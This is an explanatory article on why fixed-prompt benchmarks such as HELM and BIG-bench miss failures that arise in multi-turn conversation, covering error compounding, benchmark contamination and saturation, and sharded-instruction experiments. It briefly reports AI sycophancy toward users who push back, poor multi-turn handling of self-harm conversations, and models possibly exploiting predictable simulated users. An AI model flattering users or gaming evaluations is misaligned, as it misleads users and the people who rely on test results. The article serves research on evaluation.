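# Why fixed-task benchmarks such as HELM and BIG-bench miss failures in conversation, and which tests find them

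## What HELM and BIG-bench measure

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) and BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) are two large collections of tests for language models, both released in 2022. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. It produces the continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Higher temperatures give more varied answers.

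Most people know language models as chatbots. One message from the user and the model's reply to it make up a turn. Before each new reply, the model reads the history, which is all the messages and replies so far, so a mistake in the first reply is part of the input to the second.

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. In a fixed-task benchmark, the designers choose every input in advance, so the model's answers don't affect what comes next. In an interactive evaluation, later inputs depend on what the model has already said or done. If a question has a short known answer, a few lines of code can score the model's output by comparing it with that answer. For longer answers, researchers often use a second language model, called a judge model, to do the scoring. HELM and BIG-bench rely mostly on known answers.

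### How HELM turns a question into a score

HELM was created because language models were hard to compare. Developers chose their own test datasets, and the original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had none in common. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) calculated that the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. They raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions.

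HELM's basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, who produced it and when. The language is always English, although some scenarios cover particular dialects. Since nobody could test every combination, the team chose 16 core scenarios from six tasks that they considered user-facing: question answering (nine of the 16), ranking of search results, summarisation, sentiment analysis, detection of toxic comments, and miscellaneous text classification.

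In practice, a HELM scenario is a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. One core scenario uses MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice papers for American exams. One anatomy question asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the reference answer is homeostasis.

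Liang and colleagues turn this item into a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the real question. The first line introduces multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions follow, including one about the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) with the answer C. Then comes the test question, with its choices lettered A to D, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The temperature is 0, and the output limit is one token, which restricts the model to a single letter. It cannot explain itself, express doubt or ask what the questioner wants to know. The item counts as correct if the letter is D.

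HELM gives every model the same solved examples for all the test questions in a run. Because the choice of examples can change the result, HELM repeats each run three times with different ones. It uses at most 1,000 test questions per scenario.

Accuracy, the first of HELM's seven metrics, is the share of answer letters that the model gets right. Calibration measures how well the model's probabilities match its record. If it gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 should be right. For robustness, HELM adds typing errors and changes capital letters, then counts the worst result for each question. For fairness, it rewrites questions in African American English or swaps words that indicate race or gender. Efficiency covers the time and computation that a model needs. The last two metrics, bias and toxicity, apply to generated prose and not to single letters, so MMLU gets five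 of the seven. Because of gaps like this, HELM has 98 of the 112 possible pairings of core scenario and metric.

The one-letter format greatly affects scores. Instead of showing all the options together, a tester can put each one in a separate prompt and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short description, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% with the options shown separately and 30.2% with them shown together. Guessing would give about 25%. An accuracy figure therefore describes a model together with a question format. Later experiments with people found that scores in HELM's format are a poor guide to how well users do with a model's help.

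Besides its core scenarios, HELM has 26 targeted scenarios that isolate particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, factual knowledge, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation. The overall ranking uses only the core scenarios.

HELM bases that ranking on the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy in 2022, with a win rate above 90%. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) re-analysed HELM's results for 37 models and found that removing even a low-ranked model from the table can change which model comes first.

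For example, suppose three models are compared on five scenarios. In three scenarios, model B comes first, A second and C last. In the other two, A comes first, C second and B last. A's win rate is 70%, B's is 60% and C's is 20%, so A leads. If C is removed, B leads A by 60% to 40%, even though neither model has changed.

Perlitz and colleagues also simulated other choices of scenario by drawing repeatedly from HELM's 16. The ranking of the models, including first place, often changed. The number of questions mattered much less, and using a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranking. Models next to each other in the table often swapped places, while models further apart kept their order, so HELM's ranking is fairly dependable for broad tiers but not for first place.

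### A conversation that the model did not have

One of the question-answering scenarios, QuAC (Question Answering in Context), looks like an exception because its items come from conversations. Crowdworkers were hired to hold these conversations in pairs. One played a student who wanted to learn about a Wikipedia article, and the other played a teacher, who alone could read it. In a sample item about Daffy Duck, the student asks about the character's origin, and the teacher replies that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asks what he was like in that episode. The earlier exchange is needed to understand "that episode", so the item does test whether a model can use conversation history.

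HELM's version of QuAC picks one question at random from each conversation. The prompt contains the article's title, a background paragraph, the relevant section and at least two of the preceding questions with their answers. The model answers the picked question, and the score is the overlap between the words in its answer and those in the human teacher's.

In QuAC, the earlier answers come from the dataset rather than from the tested model. Suppose the model would have named the wrong cartoon in its first answer. In a real conversation, the student might go on to ask about that cartoon, or might notice the error and object. HELM instead supplies the teacher's correct answer and moves on to the next question. QuAC therefore tests how well a model reads someone else's conversation. Liang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not study interactive tasks such as dialogue, which they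 left to a companion project.

### What HELM's designers left out, and why

Liang and colleagues deliberately recorded what was missing. They first laid out the possible scenarios and metrics, then marked the ones they had covered. For the metrics, they went through the calls for papers of AI conferences and listed every desirable property mentioned. Several conferences included user experience and interaction.

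*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* narrows this long list to seven metrics by keeping the properties that a tester can measure by sending text to a model and reading its output, without assumptions about the product or the society around it. This excludes user experience, which the paper groups with trustworthiness and accessibility as properties that require knowledge of the broader social context. The paper later names user experience as one of the missing metrics that most deserve attention, since people increasingly use models as interfaces. *Language Models are Changing AI*, a shorter account for general readers by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, also lists "metrics that capture human-LM interaction" among the gaps in HELM's first version, along with languages other than English and newer uses such as copywriting.

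Scale was another reason. Some researchers had already run tests in which people talk to a model and try to make it fail. Liang and colleagues called this work very relevant but too difficult to scale. Their own evaluation took 4,939 runs and more than 17 million queries, too many for people to carry out by hand. It cost about $38,000 for the commercial models and used 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

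They also had a reason to test models rather than products. A company's customer-service chatbot combines a model with the company's own instructions, documents and interface. If two such chatbots get different scores, the cause may be the model or any of these additions. Giving each model the same plain prompt removes that doubt and is a sound choice for comparing models, but the result describes each model under only one kind of use. Liang and colleagues say that they treat prompts as user behaviour, so they did not tune the wording to suit each model. However, their prompts place five solved examination questions before the one to be answered, and few users write prompts that way.

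"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, warns against reading too much into its results table, because organisations adapt models further for their own purposes and a model with a poor score may still suit a particular job.

Within these limits, HELM was a real advance. Earlier benchmarks had also compared models on common tests, but the 30 models in HELM had previously shared few of them. HELM ran them all on a broad range of scenarios with the same prompts. It also measured calibration and fairness on the same questions as accuracy, while most earlier benchmarks had focused on accuracy and left other qualities to separate datasets. The team published every prompt and completion, along with the code, so a reader could look up the anatomy question and see which letter each model gave. HELM is also much easier to repeat than a test in which every conversation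 takes its own course.

### BIG-bench

BIG-bench collected tasks from contributors, whereas HELM's designers started from a map of uses. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench, says in its abstract that more than 400 authors at 132 institutions contributed 207 tasks. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* reported 204 tasks in 2022, and the organisers continued to accept new ones after that. The name refers to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

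Contributors to BIG-bench looked for tasks that language models could not yet do, and the review criteria required each task to be new and not fully solvable by the models of the day. The subjects range from linguistics and childhood development to physics, social bias and software development. The aim was to learn how abilities grow as models get larger, and so anticipate what the next models might do. The organisers also chose a smaller set, BIG-bench Lite, for people who lacked the resources to run every task.

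Tasks come in two formats. A JSON task is a list of inputs paired with targets, stored in JSON, a common text format for data. The software gives the model each input and compares the output with the target. This is the clearest example of a fixed task, because the list is complete before any model is tested.

A programmatic task is a Python program. According to Synced, the program can have a model continue a text, or it can compute the conditional log probability of a target given an input. The second measure doesn't require the model to generate an answer. The program takes the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target, given the input and the target's earlier tokens, and adds up the logarithms. If one possible answer gets a higher total than another, the model assigns that answer a higher probability.

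Unlike a list of pairs, a program can also read a model's answer, build a new input from it and query the model again, or pass one model's output to another and let the two play a game. Such a task is an interactive evaluation in the strict sense, because later inputs depend on earlier answers, so BIG-bench's format is not wholly static. However, the model still interacts only with a program or another model, not with a real user who has their own aims and gaps in knowledge.

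For BIG-bench, a team of human experts performed all the tasks without the model to provide a baseline. Comparing their scores with the model's shows which does better on a task alone, but not how well a person would do with the model's help, as chatbot users usually work.

*Beyond the Imitation Game* reports that performance and calibration improved with model size, but that both were poor in absolute terms and compared with people. Tasks on which models improved gradually tended to depend on knowledge or memorisation, while those on which they improved suddenly at a certain size more often involved reasoning in several steps. These sudden jumps were sensitive to the details of how a task was specified, similar to the effect of question format in HELM. Social bias usually grew with model size when the context was ambiguous, although prompting could reduce it.

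### Successors, contamination and saturation

The models in the original tables are long obsolete, and both benchmarks have changed. HELM now has a compact version, HELM-Lite, with ten scenarios. It keeps MMLU, several other question-answering sets and two sets of mathematics problems from the original's targeted scenarios. It adds medical examination questions, translation and a newer collection of legal reasoning tasks. It omits QuAC, so it lacks even the conversations that the original borrowed from that dataset.

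By May 2025 the best models had little room left to improve on parts of HELM-Lite. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) lists top scores that month of 97.2% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 95.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The top score on MMLU was 80.9%.

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, which makes its score overstate its ability. Liang and colleagues raised this problem in their 2022 paper on HELM. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so the HELM team could only flag the cases that developers had admitted.

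To show the worst case of contamination, Hasan and colleagues trained small, old models with fewer than 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) directly on HELM-Lite's public test questions. After training on the MMLU test set alone, one with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, higher than every model on the leaderboard, but below 3% on the nine other scenarios. They then trained the same model on nine scenarios, leaving out OpenBookQA. It outscored the leaderboard's top models on all nine but scored 0% on OpenBookQA.

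Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that no serious developer trains a model this way, and the experiment does not show that any model on the leaderboard owes its place to memorised answers. It does show that a high score on public questions cannot by itself rule out memorisation. Because HELM is open, its results are easy to check but also easy to inflate.

A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best models score so close to one another, and to the highest score anyone reaches, that its scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone might produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to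 its standard error and near 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 percentage points, so R was 0.30 and the index 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how they calculate noise. To stop very large test sets from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions. A test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22, which makes the noise look larger and the benchmark look more saturated. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation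 than of how many are no longer useful.

Seven of the datasets behind HELM's core scenarios, including MMLU and QuAC, are among the 60. TruthfulQA, a HELM dataset that asks about common misconceptions, had an index of 0.55 and could still separate the top models to some extent. Akhtar and colleagues excluded BIG-bench because it lacked recent enough leaderboard data, which suggests that developers no longer routinely report results on the full collection.

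BIG-Bench Hard, the best-known offshoot of BIG-bench, is a selection of tasks that earlier models found difficult. Akhtar and colleagues list it among the older benchmarks that remain unsaturated, which by their definition means that the top five reported scores still differ by more than the noise. This is weak evidence that the tasks are hard for 2026 models because, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, many leaderboards omit recent models, and a table that mixes old and new models will show a wide gap.

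The usual proposal for both problems is to keep test questions hidden. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to settle the matter. They recommend larger test sets, regular replacement of questions and clear rules for retiring a benchmark. Hasan and colleagues want private or changing tests alongside the public ones. These measures would make scores more trustworthy as measures of how well a model responds to a prompt somebody else has prepared, which is what HELM and BIG-bench were mostly built to measure. But even a new, secret set of questions is fully written before the model gives its first answer.

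## Why answers to fixed prompts do not determine behaviour in a conversation

A score from fixed prompts and a score from conversations are both averages, but the model's earlier replies affect only the conversation score.

### Two averages

A fixed-task score is an average over inputs that the designers have chosen:

F = Σ D(x) · M(y | x) · s(x, y)

Here x is an input, such as HELM's anatomy question, D(x) is its share of the test, and y is a possible answer. M(y | x) is the probability that model M gives answer y to x. The score s(x, y) is 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. Σ means the sum over every possible pair of input and answer.

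For a conversation of n turns, let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages and m₁, m₂ and so on the model's replies. The full sequence from u₁ to mₙ is a trajectory, τ. An interactive score is an average over trajectories:

V = Σ P(τ) · S(τ)

S(τ) is the score of the whole trajectory, and P(τ) is the probability that it occurs:

P(τ) = U(u₁) · M(m₁ | h₁) · U(u₂ | h₁, m₁) · M(m₂ | h₂) · … · M(mₙ | hₙ)

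Here hₜ is the history the model reads before its t-th reply, including the user's latest message. So h₁ is u₁, and h₂ is u₁, m₁ and u₂. U is the probability that a user drawn from the people the test is meant to represent writes a particular message, given the conversation so far. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this formula, with the score given only at the end of the conversation.

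If every conversation had a single turn and the first messages came from D, the two scores would be equal. With more turns they can differ, because the probability of reaching h₂ depends on the model and D does not. Suppose that in the Daffy Duck conversation a model names the wrong cartoon with probability 0.05, and a user who has read the wrong title asks about that cartoon with probability 0.6. The model then gets a question about the wrong cartoon in 3% of conversations (0.05 × 0.6), but never in QuAC.

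A fixed set may therefore contain none of the histories in which a model fails. Two models could answer every prompt in the set identically, and so have the same F, while one admits its mistakes in conversation and the other defends them.

### How small errors compound

Researchers found this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play a racing game and Mario Bros. A program that copies a good driver learns mostly from views of the middle of the track. After one bad turn it may be at the edge, which the recordings rarely show, so a second mistake is more likely.

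Their result starts from an error rate, ε, which is how often the program departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert reaches. The task has n steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it:

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + n²ε

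With an error rate of 0.05 and ten steps, the program could make up to five more mistakes than the expert. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.5. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the upper bound.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains the square for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. The program makes its first mistake on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it gets step t and every later step wrong, which is n − t + 1 steps. The square arises because the first mistake can fall on any of n steps and can lead to as many as n wrong steps.

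This is a worst case, although some tasks reach it. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, uεn, which grows only in proportion to length. It applies when an expert who took over after any single mistake could keep the extra cost below u. But here ε is the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches, which a tester can learn only by running the program.

Training can also avoid quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the number of recordings a program needs can grow in proportion to the length of the task. This requires that the expert is consistent, that the program could in principle match the expert, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. The program must also train with logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and penalises it for giving the expert's choice a low probability. A fixed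 score still cannot rule out quadratic growth, because the older inequality remains tight even for tasks with only three possible states.

QuAC's prompts already include a human teacher's correct answers, so they are like the situations that the expert reaches. A chatbot with 95% accuracy on such prompts could still do as badly in conversation as the theorem's bound allows, though the theorem does not predict that it will.

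### Two invented models with the same first-turn score

How well a model performs in a conversation depends partly on how quickly it recovers from errors. Two hypothetical models, A and B, each go wrong with probability 0.05 per turn. Once wrong, A recovers with probability 0.5 per turn and B with probability 0.05. Both score 95% on the first turn, but in a long conversation A's errors last 2 turns on average and B's last 20.

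Let e be the probability of going wrong after a sound reply, r the probability of recovering after a wrong one, and pₜ the probability that reply t is wrong. There are two ways for that to happen. Either the previous reply was sound and the model now goes wrong, with probability (1 − pₜ₋₁)e, or the previous reply was wrong and the model fails to recover, with probability pₜ₋₁(1 − r). Adding the two gives:

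pₜ = e + (1 − e − r)pₜ₋₁

In the long run pₜ stops changing. Setting pₜ equal to pₜ₋₁ gives a long-run share of e/(e + r). The distance from that share shrinks by a factor of 1 − e − r each turn, and the conversation starts with no mistake, so p₀ is 0. Therefore:

pₜ = [e/(e + r)] · [1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ]

| Turn | A: share of replies wrong | B: share of replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
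| 5 | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% |
| Long run | 9% | 50% |

Over the first ten turns, A gives 0.8 wrong replies on average and B gives 2.1. Because B's rates of error and recovery are equal, its average count matches a formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen. Ross and colleagues quote that formula as a case in which mistakes grow with the square of the length while ε is small.

The most important assumption is that a mistake changes the model's chance of being right on the next turn. If r, the chance of a right reply after a wrong one, were 0.95, the model would be as likely to be right after a wrong reply as after a right one, and the share of wrong replies would stay at 5%. Anyone who treats a first-turn score as a score for the whole conversation is assuming this. If r were 0, every reply after the first mistake would also be wrong, and the share would reach 40% by turn ten and eventually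 100%.

The example also keeps e and r constant, which may be wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even the largest ones. For a model like that, e rises during a conversation and the table's estimates are too optimistic. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so not all language models have this problem.

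*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the levelling-off. It measured how far three open models' word probabilities moved from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model, over short conversations. The distance settled at a different level for each model instead of growing without limit, and reminding the models of the goal lowered it. This distance measures difference from another model, not error, but it behaves like pₜ.

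The value of r also depends on the user, who raises it by pointing out a mistake and may lower it by building on one.

Real models can differ in the same way as A and B. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic reports how often its Claude models responded appropriately in tests about suicide and self-harm. One test used single messages with a clear risk, and another used conversations of several turns. In a third, the models had to continue real conversations begun by older Claude models, which had sometimes responded badly.

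| Model | Single messages | Several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three tests use different cases, so scores may drop from one column to the next partly because the cases are harder. Comparing models within a column avoids that problem. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages and 55 points apart when they have to recover from a poor start.

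### Four omissions

A fixed-task score leaves out the model's own earlier replies, the user's reactions, the product around the model, and any outcome other than the quality of a final answer. A test can cover one of these without covering the others.

A tester can send the model a prepared list of messages and let it answer each in turn. This requires no user, and it keeps the model's own replies in the conversation, where they can affect its later answers. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) isolate that effect by altering or removing the earlier replies. The tester's messages still don't respond to anything the model writes.

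A model's behaviour can depend on users' reactions as well as on the topic. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found it in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they did not. Pushback may be more common in conversations that are already difficult, so it may not explain the whole difference. But a prompt written in advance cannot include an objection to what the model being tested has just said.

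Claude.ai gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that it reads before the conversation) that covers sensitive topics. A second, smaller model checks for signs of crisis and triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic ran the tests in the table above without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so people using the website might have fared better than the percentages indicate.

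The last omission is S(τ), the score of the trajectory. Even a test with real conversations may grade only the final answer and leave out how long the user took to get it, what went wrong on the way, or what the user did afterwards. HALIE, HELM's companion project on interaction, was designed to measure some of this. Transcripts don't record all of it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

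### Judging trajectories

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a general definition that covers these choices: an evaluation is a mapping, E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgments, and E is the procedure for turning evidence into a judgment. For HELM's anatomy question, the evidence is one letter and the procedure compares it with the answer key. In an interactive evaluation, X includes trajectories in which the system's earlier behaviour affects what it encounters later, and E turns them into judgments about the whole system.

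Their definition excludes conversations whose later messages are fixed in advance, however many turns they have, but allows a fixed list of tasks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, cites Asuka-Bench, which gives every model the same 50 web-development tasks. The model can revise its code after feedback from a browser, so the later steps depend on its earlier work.

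Xuan and colleagues sort interactive evaluations along two axes. One is what the system interacts with:

- tools and environments, such as websites or operating systems
- users, real or simulated
- other AI agents
- hybrid and changing systems, which combine these, often with memory that lasts between sessions

The other axis is what the evaluator judges:

- task success
- process quality and efficiency
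- recoverability and robustness
- safety, alignment and social competence

Suppose a model handles a refund for a simulated customer. If the model passes whenever it refunds the right amount, the test belongs under users and task success. If the customer gives a wrong order number and the evaluator checks whether the model notices the mistake and fixes any problems it caused, the same conversation tests recoverability.

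When Xuan and colleagues placed a selection of prominent benchmarks on this grid, most fell under task success and few under recoverability and robustness. They chose the benchmarks for their influence and use, and do not claim to cover the whole field. Still, the result suggests that many interactive tests record whole trajectories but discard most of the evidence in them. In the invented example, such a test would catch B's wrong answers at turn ten but not show that poor recovery caused them.

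The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment showing that its scheme leads to better tests. Xuan and colleagues accept that such tests are expensive and hard to reproduce, and that models may learn to exploit a predictable simulated user. They recommend interactive tests only where a claim about a system depends on interaction. HELM's format is cheaper and cleaner for testing whether a model knows anatomy.

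### Could a large enough fixed set cover every history?

Adding more fixed prompts cannot cover every conversation history, because the number of histories grows too fast. If the user had only ten meaningfully different messages to choose from at each turn, and the model only ten different replies, each turn would multiply the possible histories by 100. After four turns there would be 100 million, more than five times the number of queries in HELM's entire evaluation. Anthropic's third test is still informative, because it adds histories in which the conversation has already gone wrong.

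Testing a model on a sample of conversation histories might be enough, but only if the sample comes from the histories that this model and its users produce. To collect those, a tester has to let the model talk to users, which is already an interactive evaluation. The next model will produce different histories, so the tester would need a new sample.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for a sample from the wrong population by reweighting it. Recorded conversations with an old model can each be weighted by how much more likely they would be with the new model. The user's probabilities are the same for both models and cancel, which leaves the product of M_new(mₜ | hₜ) / M_old(mₜ | hₜ) over all the turns. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give each of the ten replies in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of 1,024. A few conversations can then determine the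 result, which is the problem that the title of *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) refers to. Reweighting also cannot account for replies that the old model never gave.

Jiang and colleagues built a better estimator, which avoids multiplying ratios turn by turn and uses a pretrained language model to generalise from recorded conversations. Its estimates tracked human ratings of dialogue systems more closely than earlier automatic methods did. But they note that recorded conversations can hardly cover everything a new system might say, and that the estimates are less accurate when the new system's behaviour is far from what was recorded.

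*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models perform when given another model's conversation history. In this benchmark, a simulated user reacts to the tested model and a judge checks the final reply. The researchers found scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation. When they gave the failing model the other's conversation up to the last message and asked only for the final reply, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When they gave a passing model the history of one that had failed, it failed in 60.4%. In control runs, where models received their own earlier histories, no verdict changed.

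Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the models disagreed, so these percentages do not apply to conversations in general. On a separate set of 200 cases, the overall pass rate was 32.5% with ready-made histories and 36.5% with the reactive user. The two methods can therefore give fairly similar averages even when individual models' results depend heavily on whose conversation they continue.

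*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, uses fixed histories so that every model gets the same context and an unexpected reply can't make a prepared follow-up nonsensical. However, *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests how models call software functions during a conversation, acknowledges that correct earlier turns may serve as worked examples and inflate the scores on later ones.

*TurnWise* (2026) reports that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the tested models' scores but usually not their order. Testing every model on the same conversation history may therefore be good enough for ranking them, even when it does not accurately predict how often each one will fail with its own users.

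## When the user gives the task in pieces

People often begin with a request that leaves out necessary information, then supply the rest over the next few messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks from existing fixed-task benchmarks and gave models the same information either in one message or over several. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information was spread over several messages. The tasks and grading stayed the same, so harder questions cannot explain the drop. The paper first came out in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR named it one of its outstanding papers in 2026.

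### How one instruction becomes several messages

Sharding means splitting one complete instruction into pieces, called shards, that the user reveals over several turns. In one example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems that HELM-Lite also uses, Andrew has baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450, and each mini version has a third as many. The task is to find the total calories in all the mini pastries, which is 85,000 (200 rolls × 200 calories + 300 muffins × 150 calories).

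In the sharded version, the user first asks only for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. Five more shards give the number of rolls, the number of muffins, the one-third rule and the two calorie counts.

Laban and colleagues made the shards in four steps. GPT-4o first marked the separate pieces of information in each instruction, and the team dropped any instruction with fewer than three. GPT-4o then rewrote each piece as something a user might say, putting the overall aim first and wording the rest to make sense in any order. Next, the team checked automatically for lost information by running the original instruction, the shards as a single list, and the list in shuffled order ten times each. They kept an instruction only if both lists scored at least 80% as well as the original. Finally, two of the researchers read every set of shards and edited or rejected those that sounded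 unnatural. The manual work took about three hours per 100 instructions.

The result was 627 instructions in six tasks:

- Code: write a Python function
- Database: write a query in SQL, the standard database language
- Actions: call software functions, for example to play certain songs for a certain time
- Math: solve a word problem
- Data-to-text: write a caption for a table
- Summary: summarise about 20 documents, with citations

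The first four tasks have right and wrong answers, which score 100 and 0. The last two use a scale from 0 to 100.

### The simulated conversation

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one shard, whichever fits best. If the tested model asks how many calories a muffin has, the simulated user can reply with the shard that gives the number. Nobody tells the tested model that information is missing or that more will follow.

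GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. When the model attempts an answer, GPT-4o-mini extracts it from the reply, and the original benchmark's method grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and the best attempt's score counts. The model therefore gets several chances in a conversation but only one when it receives the whole instruction at once. Data-to-text and Summary don't use a simulated user to choose among the shards, and every reply counts as an attempt.

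Laban and colleagues read several hundred of these conversations and found that the simulated user, the sorting or the extraction went wrong in fewer than 5% of them. The errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of the conversations, which is far too rare to explain a 39% drop.

The main experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest available. Two of them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before answering. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three conditions, at temperature 1. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

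### What the conditions rule out

The study uses five ways to deliver the same information. The first version of the paper (2025) explains the purpose of each most fully.

| Condition | What the user sends | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | The baseline score |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message | Whether the new wording lowers the score |
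| SHARDED | At most one shard per turn | The effect of spreading the information out |
| RECAP | As SHARDED, plus a last message listing every shard | Whether a full restatement rescues the conversation |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | Whether constant reminders are enough |

CONCAT is the most important control because it checks whether sharding itself lost information or made the wording confusing. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so most of the 39% drop comes from spreading the information over several turns. The three weakest models were more sensitive to the new wording and kept only 86% to 92% of their FULL scores.

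Laban and colleagues ran RECAP and SNOWBALL on two models and the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

In SNOWBALL, each new message repeats everything the user has said so far. The models still scored far below FULL, so forgetting what the user said earlier cannot be the whole problem. The RECAP results suggest that the model's own replies contribute. The last message in RECAP contains the same information as the single message in CONCAT, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's failed answers.

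RECAP probably overstates how much the remedy helps, though. It adds one more attempt to a finished conversation, so if it is also scored on the best attempt, the score cannot fall. It also tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, and it requires knowing which message will be the user's last.

GPT-4o's average rose by only about one point when the system prompt included a hint that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask.

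### Two figures for the same drop

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or a relative drop of 28%. Neither matches the reported 39%, so that figure is not another way of stating the same result.

The 39% drop comes from the results table. Laban and colleagues divided each model's SHARDED score on each task by its FULL score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.3 on Database with the full instruction and 43.8 with shards, so it kept 45% of its score. It kept 84% on Data-to-text and an average of 64.5% over the six tasks. The average over all 15 models was 61%, which is a drop of 39%.

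The scores in that table have unweighted averages of about 67 for FULL and 40 for SHARDED, a fall of 27 points, or 40% in relative terms. The 90 and 65 look more like the results of a strong model on the four right-or-wrong tasks, where GPT-4.1 averaged 94 and 63. The 39% is the better summary of the experiment, but it gives small absolute losses a lot of weight. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on Summary counts as a loss of 86%.

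Every model scored lower on every task when the user gave the task in pieces. Stronger models did not consistently keep a larger share of their scores, and the two reasoning models' scores dropped about as much as the others'.

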